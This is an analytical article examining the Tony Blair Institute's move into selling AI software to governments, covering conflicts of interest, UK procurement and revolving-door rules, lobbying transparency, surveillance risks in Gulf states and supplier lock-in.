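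But i.AI struggled to attract talent, and by January 2026 it had recently wound down a tool for civil servants, according to Geoghegan and colleagues. They didn't name the tool or explain the decision. It was probably Redbox, an assistant that summarised documents and helped officials write drafts. By then, Microsoft and others were selling similar assistants. If those products made Redbox unnecessary, the former employee's question about OpenAI had already been answered at i.AI, which Gilbert set up.

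The closure doesn't reflect badly on her, since she had left about a year earlier, and stopping work on a tool that people can buy elsewhere is often sensible. TBI could find it harder to stop because it would have customers who had paid for a licence and expected support, while a team inside government can move its engineers to another project.

TBI should at least attract engineers whom the civil service could not afford, because it can pay more. But i.AI, Gilbert's old team, published the code for its tools, so TBI may end up asking governments to pay for something similar to what i.AI gave away. The experience of i.AI also suggests that TBI would do better with the delivery dashboard, which has a specific purpose, than with the policy black box. A general assistant might summarise policies as well as the black box would.

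Faculty, which wrote the 2024 paper on AI in government with TBI, is a more encouraging example because it shows that a fairly small British company can build a valuable business by applying AI to government. It built AI systems for public bodies, including one that forecast demand for hospital beds during the Covid pandemic, without training a leading language model. The consulting firm Accenture has since bought it.

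TBI would find Faculty difficult to copy, though. Faculty also worked for private companies, so it did not depend on governments alone. It could raise money from investors and offer its engineers shares, whereas TBI has no shares to sell or give away. TBI could set up a for-profit subsidiary and sell part of it, but the investors would expect a return.

Accenture is also one of Palantir's partners on the NHS platform. Even a successful specialist like Faculty became part of a larger company that works with Palantir. TBI may find it more realistic to partner with one of these firms, as the former employee suggested, than to compete with them.

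## What conflicts arise when a government's adviser also sells it software?

TBI's access to presidents and prime ministers would help it sell software but also creates a conflict of interest. An adviser helps a government decide what its problem is and what kind of tool would solve it. If the adviser's employer sells such tools, it benefits when the advice leads the government to buy them. Nobody has shown that TBI sold a government a tool that its own advisers had recommended. British law deals with this conflict mainly once a purchase is under way, and it does not cover TBI's foreign customers.

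### How advice can become a sale

Suppose a finance minister asks a TBI adviser why tax revenue is falling. The adviser finds that the tax office, the customs service and the company register keep separate records. She recommends software to link them and flag suspicious tax returns, and mentions that her colleagues in London are building some.

She may be right at every step, but perhaps the tax office already had more suspicious returns than its four inspectors could follow up. The country would do better to hire more inspectors, which would earn TBI nothing. Homeowners run the same risk when a damp-proofing company offers a free survey. The surveyor may be honest, but is still more likely to recommend damp-proofing than clearing the gutter.

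Advisers know how a ministry works, which is still a good reason to let them build software for it. The conflict of interest is manageable if the adviser declares it and someone else chooses the supplier.

When former staff accused TBI of promoting Oracle, it answered that it took no part in its clients' technology purchases. TBI could not use that defence when selling its own software.

### Fraud detection in a paper and a job advert

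In July 2026 the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) released *Where Do I Start?*, a paper for finance ministers. It urged governments to use AI and data to find money they were losing, without waiting to replace their old computer systems. Software could compare payrolls, invoices, tax returns and customs declarations to find inflated prices, undeclared income and "ghost workers", who draw a salary but do no work or don't exist. A small task force close to the political leadership, much like a delivery unit, would make sure officials acted on the results.

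Much of this matches the AI Incubator's advert for a principal engineer, which closed six months earlier and listed fraud detection among the team's planned tools. A finance minister persuaded by the paper would be a natural customer for the team.

This overlap does not prove that TBI wrote the paper to sell anything. The paper names no TBI product, TBI does not appear to have announced a fraud tool, and many other companies sell fraud detection. An organisation that believes AI can catch fraud might well write about the idea and also try to build the tools.

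One recommendation suits TBI well. It calls for donors to support partners who can "bridge technical, institutional and delivery challenges" instead of paying for work on each one separately. Once TBI had engineers as well as advisers, few organisations would fit that description better.

Most of the paper's examples don't require the kind of AI that TBI's team builds. Nigeria removed 50,000 ghost workers in 2016 and Ghana removed about 26,600, both by linking the payroll to verified identities. The reported savings are large but hard to compare, at about $1,000 a month per ghost worker in Nigeria and $320 in Ghana. A neutral adviser would tell other governments that they could copy either scheme with an ordinary database.

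Brazil's customs authority relied more on AI, using software that scores every import declaration for risk. It reported that the 1% of declarations scored riskiest contained 22% of the classification errors. Inspectors who started with those would find errors 22 times as often as if they picked declarations at random.

In the paper, TBI warned governments against "vendor-led problem definition", which means letting a seller decide what the problem is, and told them to avoid contracts that locked them in. This advice is sound and applies to TBI too, but TBI did not mention in the paper that it had a team building AI products for governments.

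### The Treasury panel

In Britain, TBI advises the government on AI alongside companies that sell it. *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the Treasury had set up a panel with IBM, Faculty and TBI to examine individual AI programmes and recommend how the government should adopt AI more widely. James Murray, the minister in charge of public spending, chaired its first meeting on 25 February 2026, and Gilbert reportedly attended for TBI.

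The Guardian reported that campaigners likened this to consulting foxes about the henhouse. Murray answered that the panel would give the government "the hard truths on our approach to AI" and advise it on where to invest. The Treasury said it would combine the panel's work with input from academics and the wider public sector.

The campaigners' comparison fits IBM and Faculty best, because they already sell to the British government. TBI has no known British customer for its AI tools, but Gilbert runs a team that makes them. UK Research and Innovation's profile describes her as the head of TBI's AI Innovation Lab, which is probably the AI Incubator under a new name. The panel may well give good advice on which AI projects to expand. It is less likely to tell the Treasury to buy less AI, because no known attendee of the first meeting works for an organisation that would gain from that.

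### Secondments

openDemocracy reported that TBI had hired the senior civil servant leading the government's AI programme and then lent them straight back to the same department. The civil servant was Gilbert, and the department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

Gilbert's employer at that point seems to have been the Ellison Institute of Technology, not TBI. She told openDemocracy (2026) that she had returned "via a secondment from the Ellison Institute" to help hand over her old team. According to OpenUK's profile from the same period, the Ellison Institute employed her and lent her to DSIT for one day a week and to TBI for another. TBI told openDemocracy that she had agreed to help oversee her team's transfer, and she joined TBI itself four months later.

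openDemocracy's opening claim appears to be wrong about who employed Gilbert, but it was right that her roles overlapped. She was advising DSIT on AI while working with TBI on what the Ellison Institute of Technology called "AI solutions" for governments. A short handover by the person who built the team is easy to justify, but less so when she was working on a similar programme elsewhere at the same time.

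Tom Westgarth, the TBI employee who worked on the government's AI plan, had a longer secondment. openDemocracy found that he spent 11 months in DSIT from November 2024, and that his LinkedIn page described him as giving "strategic steer" on the plan's priorities. TBI launched its AI Incubator about halfway through his secondment. Nothing suggests that he promoted its products. TBI replied that he had announced the secondment at the time, and the government said it made "no apologies" for bringing in outside experts, who had to follow the usual ethics rules.

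Faculty also lent DSIT a member of staff for four months from October 2024. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6m and £4.5m. But those contracts came from the education and housing departments, and Faculty was already an established supplier, so they are poor evidence that secondments help companies win contracts.

### The corporate network

TBI also takes money from companies that want to be closer to policymaking. Internal documents that Amin and Geoghegan obtained show that TBI offered members of its corporate network "networking" at party conferences and a bigger part in policy debates, for $25,000 a year or more. Members include Microsoft, Amazon and ServiceNow, a software company that has won several defence contracts. ServiceNow's president was due to introduce a conversation with the defence secretary at a TBI event. TBI disclosed that the company was supporting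 the event, but not that it belonged to the network.

Sue Hawley, who runs the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, said the network "looks and smells like a cash for access scheme". TBI said that it had done nothing "improper or contrary to rules", that it did not lobby for its members, and that it sold sponsorship to cover its costs, as other organisations do. Ian Blackford, a former MP who sits on the government's Ethics and Integrity Commission, accepted that sponsoring conference events was fine but objected to companies paying for access out of public view.

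A few days later, *Tony's minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026) quoted an unnamed source who said that at least one company had paid £500,000 to join, about 27 times the minimum fee. The article cites no document confirming the payment. The same source said TBI was basically selling a conference stand at ten times the normal price. If so, some members may have bought much less influence than they hoped.

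TBI refused to answer the new questions, accusing Democracy for Sale of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda" and of using TBI as clickbait. The newsletter does raise money from readers who dislike this kind of lobbying, but that doesn't make the £500,000 figure false, and TBI could have denied the figure.

If a government asks TBI which AI supplier to use, some of the candidates may be paying members of the network. If TBI recommends its own dashboard instead, it is competing with Microsoft, which is a member.

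### What the public can find out

The public often can't tell what TBI discusses with ministers. Corderoy and Geoghegan (2026), in *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions*, found that the Ministry of Justice had removed from its public register a June 2025 meeting between Blair and Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary. The ministry said the meeting was about party politics, which ministers need not declare, and had been listed by mistake. A month after the meeting, the ministry quoted TBI in a press release about using AI to prevent violence in prisons. Blair and Mahmood may not have discussed AI, but there is no official record to show whether they did.

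The official register of lobbyists covers only people who lobby for paying clients, according to Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026), so TBI's staff could promote its software without registering. Ministers also don't have to report WhatsApp messages or impromptu phone calls. Even so, the group counted almost 500 declared lobbying contacts about AI with British and Scottish politicians in 2025, up from 42 in 2022.

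### What British law requires

The main legal protection is the Procurement Act 2023, which governs how British public bodies buy things. It requires them to take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts of interest among the people acting for them, including ministers and anyone else who influences a decision about the purchase. The interest can be personal, professional or financial. Someone working in a department while TBI paid their salary would almost certainly have a conflict of interest if TBI wanted the contract.

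The body must then take all reasonable steps to stop the conflict from giving any supplier an unfair advantage. Under section 82 of the Act, in force since February 2025, it must exclude the supplier if the advantage is unavoidable or if the supplier refuses to take the steps needed to remove it. The body must also write a conflicts assessment before it advertises the contract. It must confirm publicly that it has done so, but the conflict rules don't require it to publish the assessment.

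The Act lets public bodies talk to suppliers before advertising a contract, and use those talks to work out what they need and even to prepare the tender. They must make sure the suppliers who take part gain no unfair advantage, and must exclude any supplier whose advantage they cannot remove.

Separate rules, called the Business Appointment Rules, cover officials who leave for jobs outside government. Since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, has advised on the most senior cases. The commission's head, Gisela Stuart, explained in *Advising on exits* that departments handle the vast majority of cases themselves.

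DSIT (2026) recorded that Liam Wilkinson, its Head of AI Incubation, left on 31 March 2026 and joined TBI 13 days later as Principal Applied AI Engineer, the job that the AI Incubator had been advertising. For a year after leaving, he may not lobby the British government for TBI or use his government contacts to win it business. An official who left for the technology company Mastek in the same month got a two-year ban.

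Nothing suggests that Wilkinson has broken his conditions, but they allow him to deal with the government on TBI work "aligned with government policy". Using more AI in public services is government policy, so this exception could cover much of what TBI does.

The Business Appointment Rules may soon change. The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2026) announced a review in April. In July, the Ethics and Integrity Commission said the government should explore penalties for people who break the rules, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026).

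### An invented bid

In a hypothetical case, a British department wants software to detect false claims for farm grants and expects to pay £2m. A TBI analyst spent last year on loan to the department and wrote its plan for the project. TBI and five other suppliers have since discussed the project with officials, and TBI now wants to bid.

The department would have to record the analyst's role in its conflicts assessment and exclude her from choosing the winner. It could give all six suppliers the plan and any sample data she had seen, with a few extra weeks to study them. It would also need to check what she wrote. If she had asked for a supplier with "experience of advising heads of government", the department should delete that requirement, because it is irrelevant to spotting false claims and would rule out nearly every supplier except TBI.

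If the whole plan favoured TBI, the department would have to start again or exclude TBI. Wilkinson could help design the software, but until the end of March 2027 he could not phone former colleagues to recommend it. With these restrictions, TBI might win fairly.

The process would be better at catching a rigged tender than bad advice. The analyst made her most important decision, to propose software instead of more inspectors, long before anyone drafted a contract. The Treasury panel works at the same early stage. Under the law, the department also judges whether an advantage is unfair, and the officials who decide may be the ones who invited TBI in.

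TBI could also offer a free trial, perhaps funded by a donor. The Act's definition of a public contract covers only contracts for payment above a certain value. After a year, the department's staff would know only TBI's software. If the department then advertised a paid contract, it would have to address TBI's advantage, but officials would already be reluctant to switch.

These rules don't bind foreign governments, which would buy TBI's software under their own laws. Those laws may be stricter than Britain's or may not be enforced. Wilkinson's lobbying ban covers only the British government, so he could have pitched to another country's minister on his first day, provided he used no confidential information. A foreign government that wanted similar protection could get much of it by having someone unconnected with TBI write the requirements and compare the bids.

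### Selling to the Gulf states

Unnamed insiders told Geoghegan and colleagues that TBI particularly wanted authoritarian Gulf states as customers. No such sale has come to light, but TBI has already worked for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, where ruling families hold power and voters cannot remove them. In a hostile newspaper column, *What does the Tony Blair Institute actually do?*, Hughes wrote that most of TBI's $121m income in 2022 came from advising foreign governments, including "repressive Arab kingdoms". The Gulf accounts for only part of that foreign work.

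TBI kept working for Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. It has argued that staying is justified because the country's social and economic reforms matter to the whole region and the West needs good relations with Saudi Arabia. The argument has some merit, since if TBI helps a ministry open clinics faster, patients benefit whoever governs them, and the ministry could easily hire a less scrupulous consultancy instead.

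Software differs from advice because a government keeps it after the adviser leaves. If an adviser resigns over a crackdown, the ministry loses her help, but a program running on the ministry's own computers will go on working. Governments with secrets to protect would probably insist on running it there.

The software's potential harm depends on the product. A delivery dashboard that tracks schools is fairly harmless. The same dashboard could track arrests, but a police chief can already do that with a spreadsheet.

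Fraud detection is more worrying because it links records about individuals. In its July paper, TBI proposed matching people, companies, bank accounts and tax numbers across databases and ranking taxpayers by risk. A tax office could use these links to find a businessman who hides his income, but a security service with access to them could find everyone who had paid a banned charity, along with their employers and business partners.

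A government could also use the ranking to disguise political punishment. If it wanted to ruin a newspaper owner, it could add a few of his companies to the list of past frauds from which the software learns. The software would then give higher scores to similar companies, including the rest of his, and the tax office could audit them all and cite the scores as the reason. He could demand to see how the scoring worked in a country with independent courts, but he might not dare to ask in an absolute monarchy.

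A government that wanted to build a social credit system would need the same linked records as the July paper's proposals. The Sociable, a technology news site, published a critic's view that the proposals themselves looked like "a social credit system", which is an exaggeration. Tax offices in democracies already estimate risk to decide whom to audit, and TBI did not suggest that a bad score should stop anyone from travelling or getting a job.

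TBI's tools would probably add little to what the richest Gulf states can already do, since those states can afford much more intrusive software from other suppliers. TBI would still be responsible for what it sold. It could log every search, insist on the right to inspect the logs, and refuse to connect police data. It does not appear to have said which governments may buy its AI tools or what they may do with them.

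### Is lock-in worse with TBI or a commercial supplier?

A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost so much that the customer puts up with a bad deal. Suppose replacing TBI's software would cost a government £400,000 in engineers' time and retraining, and the government expects to use the replacement for four years. TBI could then charge nearly £100,000 a year more than an equally good competitor without losing the customer.

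Technically, TBI's tools should be easier to leave than Palantir's hospital platform. A delivery dashboard would mostly read reports that the ministry still has, so another program could read them too. The map that ties different names to the same school would be hard to replace. The former employee's remark about owning the intellectual property suggests that TBI might own that map, in which case the ministry would have to make a new one if it left.

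A government that wants to leave its software supplier also needs honest advice about the alternatives. Ministers know that a Palantir salesman wants to sell Palantir's software, and they can ask someone else for a second opinion. If TBI is the supplier, the adviser they would normally ask may work for it. She may also have spent two years helping the president with more important matters, which would make her harder to contradict than a salesman.

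TBI might also abandon its customers. It has thin reserves and relies heavily on one donor, so in a bad year it might close the product team and leave a president's office with software that nobody maintains. Commercial suppliers drop products too, but a supplier with 954 customers has more reason to keep a product going than one with three.

Open-source code, which Gilbert has long favoured, would reduce both risks because another company could take over the software. The contract terms that TBI recommended to finance ministers in July, under which the government keeps control of its data, models and main decisions, would also reduce them. A government thinking of buying from TBI could start by asking for those terms in writing.
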